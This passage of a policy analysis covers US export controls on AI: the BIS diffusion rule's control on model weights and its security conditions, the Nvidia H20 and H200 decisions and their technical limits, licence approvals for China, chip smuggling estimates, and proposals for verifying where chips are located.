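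The EAR count an electronic transmission abroad as an export. They also count showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, known as a deemed export. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so an American company might have needed a licence before letting one of them work on its best model. However, BIS exempted regular employees of companies based in the favoured countries.

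Using a model over the internet did not count as exporting its weights, because the weights stay on the developer's server, and BIS put no new restrictions on such use. Under another part of the EAR, sending or storing technology abroad is not an export if it stays encrypted from end to end and nobody intentionally stores it in an embargoed country. An encrypted backup in Brazil would therefore probably not have needed a licence, but a server there that answered questions would have, because the weights must be decrypted to run the model.

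Some risky transfers involved no export at first. For example, an American cloud company might train a model for the US subsidiary of an Indian firm and hand over the weights inside the United States. BIS warned that the subsidiary could easily send the weights to its parent, and that the cloud company might then have helped break the law. It told cloud companies to ask such customers about their plans. If a customer intended to export the model, the cloud company was to apply for a licence or tell the customer that it needed one.

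The rule also covered models that had never been in the United States. BIS did this by extending the foreign direct product rule, which lawyers had developed for factories. If a plant abroad contains major equipment that falls under US law, the plant's products can fall under US law too. BIS treated a data centre as the plant, its chips and servers as the major equipment, and the weights as the product.

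If a French company trained a closed model in France with 2 × 10^26 operations on H100s, the EAR would apply to the weights. The company could send them to a German company under an exception, but it would need a licence to send them to a Polish one. Fine-tuning the model on other chips afterwards would not exempt the weights. The company could have avoided the rule by training the model from the start on chips outside US jurisdiction, but no one could tell from the finished file which chips had produced it.

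### Security conditions and RAND's work

Companies based in the favoured countries could store controlled weights almost anywhere without a licence if the building and the staff met three sets of conditions. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces in full the supplement that lists these conditions. The data centre had to meet the security standard that the US government sets for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, and an outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Its server core could not have windows. The operator had to vet staff for ties to foreign governments and keep the weights on machines that no other organisation used.

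The most technical condition limited how fast data could leave. For every connection that gave access to the weights, the operator had to work out how much output legitimate use required and cap output at that rate. If the weights could still leak out within six months at that rate, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined interface, such as one for querying the model. For a one-terabyte model, this restriction applied to caps above about 63 kilobytes a second, or roughly 15,000 tokens of text a second, which is far less than a popular chatbot produces.

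These ideas closely resemble those in a study of how to protect weights that RAND (2024) had published the previous May. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. The study identified 38 ways to steal weights and defined five levels of security against increasingly capable attackers, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the study.

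RAND concentrated on weights for much the same reasons as BIS. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, but running it cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, so someone who steals the weights avoids most of the expense. The researchers also thought weights were easier to protect than a model's design, which an engineer can memorize. The files are so large that a company can notice when they are being transferred out, and most users never need to read them directly. The study therefore recommended "copy-resistant interfaces", and the rule applies that idea through output caps and narrow interfaces. The study also excluded published models.

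Jeff Alstott, one of the study's six authors, had also proposed security requirements for models above 10^26 in his Senate testimony. But BIS did not name RAND in the rule. It credited technical experts across the government, and many of the building requirements come from existing federal standards. RAND's interviewees could also have given officials the same advice directly. Lennart Heim, by then at RAND, published a detailed explanation of the framework in January 2025, but he was commenting on a finished rule. The H100 arithmetic behind the allocations shows that someone with technical knowledge helped draft them, but not who.

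### The objections

Nvidia criticised the rule on the day BIS announced it. Ned Finkle, who ran its government affairs, said that officials had drafted it in secret and that it would control technology found in ordinary gaming computers. He was right that cards such as the RTX 4090 meet the performance threshold for control under 3A090.a. But the rule also extended an existing exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centres to every country outside the embargoed group, so Nvidia could have kept selling the cards in those countries without a licence.

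The commercial objection to the framework was stronger. Companies in the middle group of countries could not be sure of getting enough American chips for a large project, which gave them a reason to look for another supplier. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the new administration to keep the security standards but drop the quantity limits, because he expected the limits to push the affected countries toward China.

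The favoured group included only ten of the EU's 27 members, so Portugal faced purchase limits that Spain did not. The European Commission said it was concerned and argued that selling to the whole EU without limits was in America's interest.

Supporters of the rule, including Anthropic, thought the danger of smuggling and of training abroad justified the limits. Anthropic even asked BIS to reduce the allowance for small orders. Supporters could also answer that China had few chips to sell. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS under Trump, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most or all of them inside China. This reply is good for 2025 but weaker for later years, because limits on American chips would have encouraged Chinese companies to expand.

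Critics of compute thresholds had a stronger case against 4E091 than against the earlier reporting rules. Those rules only added paperwork, but under 4E091 the developer of a harmless model above the threshold could expect to be refused a license to export its weights to most of the world. A company could still send a dangerous model trained with 10^25 operations anywhere, because it fell below the threshold. BIS called compute "a reasonable proxy" for performance and promised to consider better measures as they appeared. BIS could also point out that foreign customers could still use the most advanced models over the internet.

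DeepSeek's success raised a different problem, because the company published its methods as well as its weights. In a later report, RAND extended its framework to such techniques and found them far harder to contain than weights, because they are spread across code, documents and people's knowledge. Even a perfect control on weights would not have stopped foreign developers from copying the methods. Limits on chips would still have mattered to those who did, since serving millions of users takes many chips however cheaply the developer trained the model.

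### How the rule ended

On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Kharon, a company that sells compliance data, reported that the department also found the requirements "burdensome". BIS had estimated that the rule would lead to only 800 more submissions from companies, but that figure did not include the work of securing data centres or lost sales.

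The department's press release did not repeal the rule, because a press release cannot change the text of the EAR. One version said that the department had "announced" a rescission, and the other said that it had "initiated" one. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for a legal opinion in November 2025, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews the executive branch for Congress, answered in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). It found that the promise not to enforce was itself a rule, which the department should have sent to Congress before it took effect. The department had argued that it was only explaining how it would use its discretion.

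Exporters had to work with this uncertainty for 18 months. The doubt over sales to Chinese companies' offices abroad lasted until BIS issued guidance, which Greenberg Traurig dates to 31 May 2026. BIS had sent a replacement rule to the White House for review that February but withdrew it in March, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed most of the framework, including 4E091, its control on model weights, on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricted renting computing power to Chinese companies. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote that rule.

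The framework seems to have failed mainly for political and diplomatic reasons. It left the new administration to enforce limits that its predecessor had chosen, and Morrison Foerster notes that the administration dropped it amid protests from industry and allied governments. Technical faults were probably not the deciding factor, since BIS could have corrected the wording on open models and lowered the allowance for small orders without giving up the rest. No court rejected the idea of treating a data centre as a factory for weights, though nobody had to comply with 4E091 long enough to bring a case.

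According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept two parts of the framework. One is an exception for companies that develop, make or store chips, which may cross several borders before they reach a customer. The other is the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. BIS still measures quantities of chips by adding up their TPP, and uses this method for the new limit on rented computing power.

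RAND's five security levels have outlasted the rule's security conditions. The 2026 *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets out requirements for data centres that could plausibly resist the most capable state attackers, which is RAND's highest level. But no entry on the US control list now covers model weights specifically, so an American company can send a closed model to a data centre in Brazil without a licence under 4E091, although the EAR's general rules on weapons and prohibited users still apply.

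## Nvidia's H20 and H200 and the limits of technical advice

The 2023 limits covered arithmetic speed and performance density but not memory bandwidth. Nvidia used that omission to design a chip for Chinese customers, the H20, and began selling it in early 2024. Engineers noticed this almost at once and could calculate fairly precisely what the chip would be good for. Whether the United States should allow the sales also depended on what the controls were meant to achieve, and the government changed course in April, July and December 2025.

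### A chip just inside the limits

The H20 uses the same piece of silicon as the H100, with much of its arithmetic circuitry switched off. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. Dividing that by its area of 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9. Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 needed neither a licence nor a notification if its density was below 3.2. The H20 was 1.3 per cent under the TPP limit and 9 per cent under the density limit.

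Nvidia gave the H20 better memory than the H100. High-bandwidth memory comes in stacks of chips beside the processor, and the H20 has six stacks where the H100 has five. The H20 holds 96 GB and reads it at 4,000 GB/s, compared with 80 GB at 3,350 GB/s for the H100. Nvidia also kept the H100's 900 GB/s link to neighbouring chips, because BIS had just deleted the interconnect limit. The A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed for the 2022 rule, had links of only 400 GB/s.

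### Memory bandwidth and the speed of an answer

A language model generates one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the model's weights from memory and do the arithmetic. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 70 gigabytes if each weight is stored in 8 bits. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it can generate at most 4,000 ÷ 70 = 57 tokens a second for one user. The H100 can read 3,350 gigabytes a second, which limits it to 48 tokens. For each token, the H20 takes 17.5 milliseconds to read the weights and about half a millisecond to do the arithmetic, so its slow arithmetic hardly matters here.

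A chip can process a prompt much faster than it can generate an answer, because the whole prompt is available from the start. The chip fetches each weight once and uses it for thousands of tokens, so its arithmetic speed is the limit. The H20 is 6.7 times slower than the H100 at arithmetic. Training reuses the weights in much the same way.

The figures below assume peak speeds and the same 70-gigabyte model. The last row scales the time DeepSeek took to train V3 on H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s.

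| Task | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing for one user | 57 tokens a second | 48 tokens a second |
| Reading a 10,000-token prompt | 4.7 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Reading that prompt and writing a 10,000-token answer | 180 seconds | 210 seconds |
| Users with 10,000 tokens of conversation each who fit on one chip | 7 | 3 |
| Training DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 chips | 380 days | 57 days |

The number of users a chip can serve at once depends on its memory capacity. The chip stores intermediate results, called the key-value cache, for every token in a conversation and rereads them to generate each new token. In a model with the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 70B, the cache for 10,000 tokens takes about 3.3 gigabytes. Once the weights are loaded, the H20 has 26 gigabytes left for the cache and the H100 has 10. These memory limits leave much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. According to Somala's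 *Ban the H20*, chips typically use about 10 per cent of that capacity when they generate tokens, compared with 30 to 50 per cent in training.

The H20 loses its advantage when an operator serves many people with short conversations. The chip can then read the weights once to write every user's next token, so the arithmetic grows with the number of users while the reading stays the same. For the 70-gigabyte model, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous users, and the H100 overtakes it at about 44. Large operators also spread a model over several chips, which leaves room for more users. Somala points out that a DeepSeek software technique also shrinks the key-value cache by over 90 per cent, which makes arithmetic the limit again for short and medium-length conversations.

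The popular claim that the H20 was better than the H100 for inference was therefore true for long answers to a few users at a time and false for much ordinary chatbot traffic.

### What independent analysts advised

The first warning came on 9 November 2023, eight days before the 2023 limits took effect. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was over 20 per cent faster than the H100 at running language models. The chip's memory bandwidth is higher than the H100's by about the same proportion. They wrote that Nvidia was "perfectly straddling the line" on peak performance and performance density.

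BIS left the limits as they were. In August 2025, Lennart Heim described the reasons for the delay in *EMERGENCY POD*, an episode of ChinaTalk, a podcast on Chinese technology policy. He said that many Biden officials had spoken in favour of acting against the H20, but that the many stakeholders had different opinions and officials ran out of time.

The warning was also easier to set aside in 2023 because the controls aimed mainly at training. Reasoning models, which generate thousands of tokens before they answer, made the H20 more valuable from late 2024. They also made it harder to separate running models from developing them, because reinforcement learning consists largely of generating attempts, and developers use one model's output to train the next. A chip that generates tokens quickly therefore helps developers build better models even if they don't use it for pre-training.

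Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes two reactions to DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025. Some observers thought R1 discredited the whole policy of restricting chips, while others thought the controls should expand to inference chips such as the H20. Somala held the second view. He wanted a ban soon because chips stay useful for inference much longer than for training, so each month of sales would add to a stock that China could use for years. He cited an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Nvidia had made over a million H20s in 2024, most of which probably went to China.

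One of Somala's arguments is weak. He says DeepSeek's R1 cost 27 times less to run than OpenAI's o1, and suggests that an efficiency advantage of this size could make up for having 15 times less hardware. But 27 is the ratio of the list prices at the time, $60 per million tokens for o1 and $2.19 for R1, and OpenAI's price presumably included a good profit margin. DeepSeek had also published its methods, so American companies could use them too.

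*The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, made a more legal argument. It appeared while Chinese companies were waiting for over 1.3 million H20s worth more than $16 billion. Existing end-use controls required a licence for chips going into Chinese supercomputers above a certain size, even if the chips were under the performance limits. IFP judged that Tencent had very probably broken this rule by putting H20s into a data centre for training a large model. If so, the government could act against the H20 without first deciding on a new performance limit.

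### The ban and its reversal

On 9 April 2025, BIS sent Nvidia an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that certain exports need a licence. Such a letter takes effect at once and needs no published rule, but it binds only the company that receives it, and other exporters may not know what it says. The government told Nvidia that the H20 might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. IFP made the same argument, but officials could have found the relevant provision in their own regulations without IFP's help.

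The technical criteria became public because Intel passed them on to its Chinese customers. A chip needed a licence if it met any one of three conditions:

| Measure | Limit (GB/s) | H20 (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 1,400 | 4,000 |
| Input and output bandwidth | 1,100 | 1,028 |
| The two added together | 1,700 | 5,028 |

BIS was now measuring memory bandwidth, the property that made the H20 good at inference. A chip just under the memory limit could generate at most 20 tokens a second with the 70-gigabyte model. The combined limit stopped designers from making up for slow memory with fast links to memory elsewhere. Nvidia responded much as it had in 2022 and 2023, with a new chip, the RTX 6000D, whose memory bandwidth was 1,398 GB/s.

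Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in the quarter to 27 April for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the letter arrived, and it expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next one.

The ban lasted about three months. On 14 July, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it that licences would be granted. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets and said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The H20's specifications had not changed since April, and no new technical finding accompanied the decision.

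In August, President Trump said he had asked Nvidia for 20 per cent of its H20 revenue from China and settled for 15. The arrangement raised legal questions that chip experts could not help with. The Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee for a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had not published a regulation implementing the arrangement.

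Trump called the H20 "obsolete". Heim told ChinaTalk that this undersold the chip, because its memory bandwidth was higher than that of the H100 or any Chinese chip. The best Chinese alternative, Huawei's Ascend 910C, reached 3,200 GB/s with foreign memory that China had not been allowed to buy since December 2024. Heim also mentioned rumours of an "H20E" with newer memory that could reach 5,000 GB/s or more with the same arithmetic speed. He warned that without a published limit on memory, nobody knew where the government would stop.

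The Chinese government did more than Washington to limit sales that autumn. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged security holes in the H20, and officials then discouraged companies from buying it. According to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), Chinese regulators later banned imports of the H20 and the RTX 6000D. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October, so 15 per cent of its Chinese revenue would have been very little.

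### Nvidia's case, and what a specification cannot settle

Nvidia argued that the controls were handing the Chinese market to Huawei. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, often said that Nvidia's share of that market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50. In April 2026 he was still arguing that conceding China "is a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

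Jordan Schneider, host of ChinaTalk, replied that Nvidia had never published the figures behind the two percentages. The percentages also don't show that Chinese chips replaced the missing American ones. If the controls shrank the whole market, Huawei's share could rise without Huawei making many more chips.

Heim thought that the quantity of chips mattered more than their quality. Officials estimated Huawei's 2025 output at no more than 200,000 AI chips, while Nvidia was projected to sell China a million H20s, five times as many. But Huawei's 910C does about five times as much arithmetic as an H20, so 200,000 of them and a million H20s have almost the same total TPP, around 2.4 billion, though the H20s have more than six times the total memory bandwidth. An analyst concerned with training could therefore conclude that the sales would double China's supply for that year, while one concerned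 with inference would see a sevenfold increase.

Chip experts can do this calculation, but the result doesn't show whether the United States should care about training or inference. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, said in the same conversation that a government would look at arithmetic speed if it wanted to stop China from training leading models, and at memory if it wanted to constrain inference. Heim doubted that a rule could separate training from inference for long, because the technology changes too quickly.

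Leicht's *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* gives the most careful argument for selling the chip, without quite endorsing it. Leicht accepts that the H20 is excellent for inference. But he argues that the United States had claimed to target only frontier AI development, and Beijing had adapted by planning to use AI throughout its economy. Beijing would take a ban on inference chips as a sign that the United States now wanted to hold back Chinese growth in general. If America was already winning, it had little reason to provoke a rival that could retaliate, for example by restricting rare materials or sabotaging American projects. Continued sales might also slow the development of Chinese software for Chinese chips.

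Heim and Leicht agree about most of the engineering. They disagree about how Beijing would react and how much a few years of extra Chinese inference capacity would matter. Leicht also raises a serious problem for the case he presents. The Trump administration wanted other countries to build on American AI hardware, but each H20 that served customers in China could free a Huawei chip for sale abroad.

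Whether American chip sales hold back Huawei is at least partly an empirical question, though not one about chip design. Heim and Leicht both expected China to keep building its own chip industry whatever Washington decided. Heim added that Chinese cloud companies were buying Huawei chips as insurance because American policy kept changing. If he is right, the policy reversals helped Huawei, including the early ones that Nvidia welcomed.

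### The decision on the H200

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 per cent of the sales. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory (141 gigabytes at 4,800 GB/s). It has nearly seven times the H20's arithmetic speed, so it is a first-rate chip for training as well as inference. Leicht's defence of the H20, which relied on the distinction between training and inference, therefore does not apply to the H200.

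The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* put the H200's processing power nine times above the maximum that the export limits allowed, and IFP said it exceeded them by almost ten times. Both ratios seem to take a TPP of 1,600 as the limit. Since the H20 shows that a chip can have a TPP of nearly 2,400 without needing a licence, a ratio of 6.6 would be fairer, though that is still a very large step.

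IFP published its study of the H200 on 7 December, the day before the announcement. It first examined Nvidia's claim that its newer Blackwell chips were 30 times better at inference, which would make the H200 seem harmless. That figure comes from comparing Blackwell chips using 4-bit numbers with H200s using 8-bit ones, on a task that suits Blackwell's larger networks, and it leaves out the H200's lower price. Per dollar, IFP found the two nearly equal for many inference tasks, though Blackwell was up to five times better for some. For training, IFP estimated that a Chinese company could match an American cluster by spending about 50 per cent more.

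IFP then estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would get between 21 and 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China. Unlimited H200 sales would shrink that lead to between 6.7 times and about 1.2 times. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction because it depends on how much Chinese companies want to spend, whether chip makers can expand production, and how widely American developers adopt 4-bit arithmetic.

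None of this stopped the decision. The Reuters report *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) says the decision followed a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang.

### Were the January 2026 limits fitted to the products?

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026 by offering case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The rule names two examples, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Published specifications for these and two newer chips show where the limits fall:

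| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Eligible for case-by-case review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,840 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 6,000 | Yes |
| *Limit* | *21,000* | *6,500* | |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |
| AMD MI355X | Over 40,000 | 8,000 | No |

The arithmetic limit is 0.4 per cent above the MI325X. A limit of 16,000 would have been enough to admit the H200 alone. Officials most likely started with the H200, added AMD's closest competing chip, the MI325X, so as not to favour one American company, and rounded up. Trump chose the H200 five weeks before the rule appeared, which supports this explanation. BIS did not explain how it arrived at either number, and it adopted the rule without asking for public comment.

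Officials may still have analysed which chips to allow. A government might reasonably decide to allow sales of chips one generation behind the best, and its limits would then only need to separate the generations. But any TPP limit between 21,000 and 36,000 would have sorted the four chips in the table the same way, so the choice of 21,000 is not based on a finding about how much computing power is dangerous.

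The way BIS counts operations does affect one chip, Nvidia's B30A. Nvidia had reportedly planned the chip, which is half of its largest Blackwell chip, for the Chinese market, but Trump had declined to allow it. On the expected specifications, the B30A scores roughly 20,000 at 8 bits and 30,000 at 4 bits. Exporters have to use the higher score, so it would not be eligible, even though IFP knew of no leading company that trained large models with 4-bit arithmetic. Its memory bandwidth, about 4,000 GB/s, would be well within the limit.

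### Conditions that only partly depend on engineering

An application also had to meet conditions on supply, customers and testing, some of them well designed. For example, the total TPP of a product shipped to China may not exceed half the total shipped to customers in the United States since the product went on sale there. A version made only for China, like the H20, therefore can't qualify under the new policy, because with no American sales its limit is zero. The rule's summary also limits the policy to chips already on sale in the United States, but the regulation itself doesn't make this a separate condition.

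It would be hard to know whether an exporter had met the manufacturing condition, which requires it to certify that production for China will not take foundry capacity away from equally or more advanced chips for American customers. TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell chips with the same 4-nanometre technology, and IFP notes that they also compete for memory and for advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory. When these are scarce, almost any H200 takes up capacity that could have gone to a Blackwell chip. Whether the capacity would have been used that way depends on TSMC's and Nvidia's plans, which a laboratory can't discover by testing the chip.

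The independent laboratory can confirm that a chip matches the exporter's description. The rule requires it to check memory capacity as well as speed, and the exporter must explain any change in the specifications since the product's launch. These precautions make sense after three rounds of chips designed to stay within the limits, but they do not establish who will use the chip.

The rule leaves it to the buyer to screen its own customers and keep out military users. The exporter submits a description of these procedures and a list of expected remote users in China and seven other countries. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that the buyer will not transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this condition would stop a company such as Alibaba from publishing those weights for anyone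 to download, as it has done with many of its models. BIS had stopped enforcing its general control on weights eight months earlier, so the condition restored a small part of that control for Chinese buyers.

Lawyers probably shaped the route the chips had to take. Baker McKenzie point out that the new policy covered only exports from the United States, so a chip sent straight from Taiwan to China still faced a presumption of denial. The day before the rule took effect, Trump had imposed a 25 per cent tariff on such chips if they entered the United States on the way to customers abroad. An H200 therefore had to travel from Taiwan to the United States, where the government collected the tariff, and then on to China. The laboratory test is the only engineering reason for the detour. Its main advantage seems to be legal, because a tariff on imports is easier to defend than a fee for an export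 licence.

### Licences and sales up to December 2026

On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published records of the licences. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) says that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the approved quantities for several buyers:

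| Buyer | Approved chips |
|---|---|
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |
| All buyers | 879,868 |

Even BYD's 4,000 H200s would do about twice as much arithmetic as the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3. The total is nearly 18 times the 50,000 chips that the abandoned diffusion framework would have let a country such as India buy over three years under ordinary licences.

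All four companies in the table were on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, although some approved buyers were added only after they got their licences. Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application, and Mast said that two firms named in Nvidia's applications were suspected fronts for smuggling. Chris McGuire, a former American official, said the approvals raised doubts about whether there had been a serious security review. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, thought that approving about one chip in four showed some restraint. But that ratio alone is weak evidence of restraint, since companies can ask for more chips than they expect to get.

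There is some evidence that the H200 approvals were rushed. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to speed them up. Nvidia said the process took more than half a year and came with strict conditions, and BIS said several agencies had taken part. The January rule could specify what evidence an application needed, but officials still had to decide how sceptically to read that evidence.

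Few of the approved chips reached Chinese data centres. Kessler told Congress on 14 July that there had been only "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that Beijing had since let ByteDance and Tencent import limited numbers, but required them to keep most of their American allowance outside the mainland. But the American policy favoured only users in China. Hong Kong may have been one of the few places that suited both governments, because it is outside the mainland and US export rules treat it as part of China.

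About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by early November, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). On 17 November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. If that sum covered all 600,000 chips, each sold for only $4,000, a third of the price that IFP's figures imply for an H20. So either most of the stockpile was not included in that quarter's sales, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

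Kress also said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason. Two days later, as the licence records came out, Nvidia's shares fell by 3.3 per cent and AMD's by 7.7 per cent. By then, Lutnick and Huang, who had just resigned, had agreed to testify before the Senate.

Few people in the American debate predicted that Beijing would turn down the H200. In December 2025, IFP expected Chinese companies to buy large numbers of them, because China had no competing chip and had not restricted the H200. Nvidia's argument about market share also depended on Chinese companies being free to choose its chips. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. Chinese companies wanted H200s, and several large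 ones obtained about 10,000 each, but their government decided how many they could import.

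## Checking where exported chips are: the Chip Security Act

An export licence names a buyer and a destination, but a chip can be moved elsewhere after delivery, and BIS has few ways to find out. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check whether exported AI chips have ended up somewhere they are not allowed. In early December 2026, Congress was preparing to attach the Act to its annual defence bill.

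Nvidia long denied that there was a problem. Jensen Huang said on a visit to Taiwan in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026, ten days after Nvidia's board reinstated him as chief executive, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips in them. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), he had never acknowledged this before.

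### Estimates of smuggling

Smuggled chips usually leave the manufacturer legally. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, described the usual route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports a similar pattern of shell companies and false paperwork in four American criminal cases involving chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

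Court cases give only a minimum for the number of smuggled chips, since they cover only the smugglers investigators caught. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, one recent set of charges concerns 917 servers. An AI server typically holds eight chips, so those servers would hold about 7,300.

Journalists have found larger flows by talking to traders and reading sales documents. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. If buyers paid $30,000 to $60,000 for each chip and its share of the server, that is 17,000 to 33,000 chips. Demand for smuggled chips was probably unusually high in those months, which followed the April 2025 ban on the H20.

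Grunewald and Tim Fist made the best-known estimate for a whole year in a June 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000. The range is wide because most of the evidence is press reports and court cases, and nobody knows how many deals went unreported. If the Financial Times figure held for a year, the total would be between 67,000 and 133,000 chips, which is within the range but does little to narrow it.

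The middle figure is about a sixth of the number of chips BIS approved for sale to China in 2026. Legal sales of the H200 have presumably reduced demand for smuggled chips of that generation. They do much less to reduce demand for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which American companies still cannot legally sell in China.

### The Megaspeed investigation

The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began looking into the company in 2024, after its own monitoring raised concerns. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to American officials cited in Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Sales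 therefore continued for at least five months after the Commerce Department began looking into the company. Senator Maria Cantwell has criticised the department's handling of the case.

Huang told senators that Nvidia staff visited a Megaspeed site and asked to inspect some servers that were still in their boxes, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). He said that Megaspeed refused and that Nvidia's general counsel put the company on a list of customers to which Nvidia would not ship. Megaspeed and Nvidia both deny wrongdoing, and an investigation does not establish that any chips went to China.

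Huang also blamed a complicated supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell those to data centres or cloud companies. Nvidia, which knows most about the chips, may therefore never deal with their final owners.

The unopened boxes are a problem for electronic checks as well as for inspectors, because a chip without power cannot transmit its location. Regulators would have to treat a missing response as a reason to send someone to look.

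### From inspecting training to finding chips

Researchers first proposed building checks into chips to verify much more than where the chips were. In March 2023, Yonadav Shavit, then a computer scientist at Harvard, published *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, on how countries could verify an agreement to limit large training runs. In his scheme, each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights it was working on. Inspectors would collect these fingerprints from a random sample of chips and compare them with the developer's account of its training.

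Shavit's scheme depends on knowing who owns the chips, since a developer could otherwise train a forbidden model on chips that inspectors didn't know about. He also proposed tracking chips through the supply chain for this reason. The later export control proposals include this tracking but little else from his scheme.

In January 2024, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers published *Secure, Governable Chips* at CNAS. They discussed what are now called hardware-enabled mechanisms, features in a chip or its built-in software that help enforce or verify a rule. They argued that many AI chips already contained most of the necessary parts, such as protected keys and the ability to refuse unauthorised software. Companies had added them to protect customers' data and stop tampering.

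RAND researchers led by Gabriel Kulp published a more specific proposal in the same month. They developed BIS's 2023 idea of chips that can communicate quickly only with a fixed set of other chips. They also proposed offline licensing, under which a chip would do a set amount of work and then stop until its owner obtained a new licence code. In April, RAND held a workshop on such mechanisms with 13 experts.

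Location verification requires much less of the chip. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne made the case for it in a 2024 IAPS report, *Location Verification for AI Chips*. The chip only has to prove its identity quickly. It doesn't need to record what it is computing, and nobody needs the power to switch it off.

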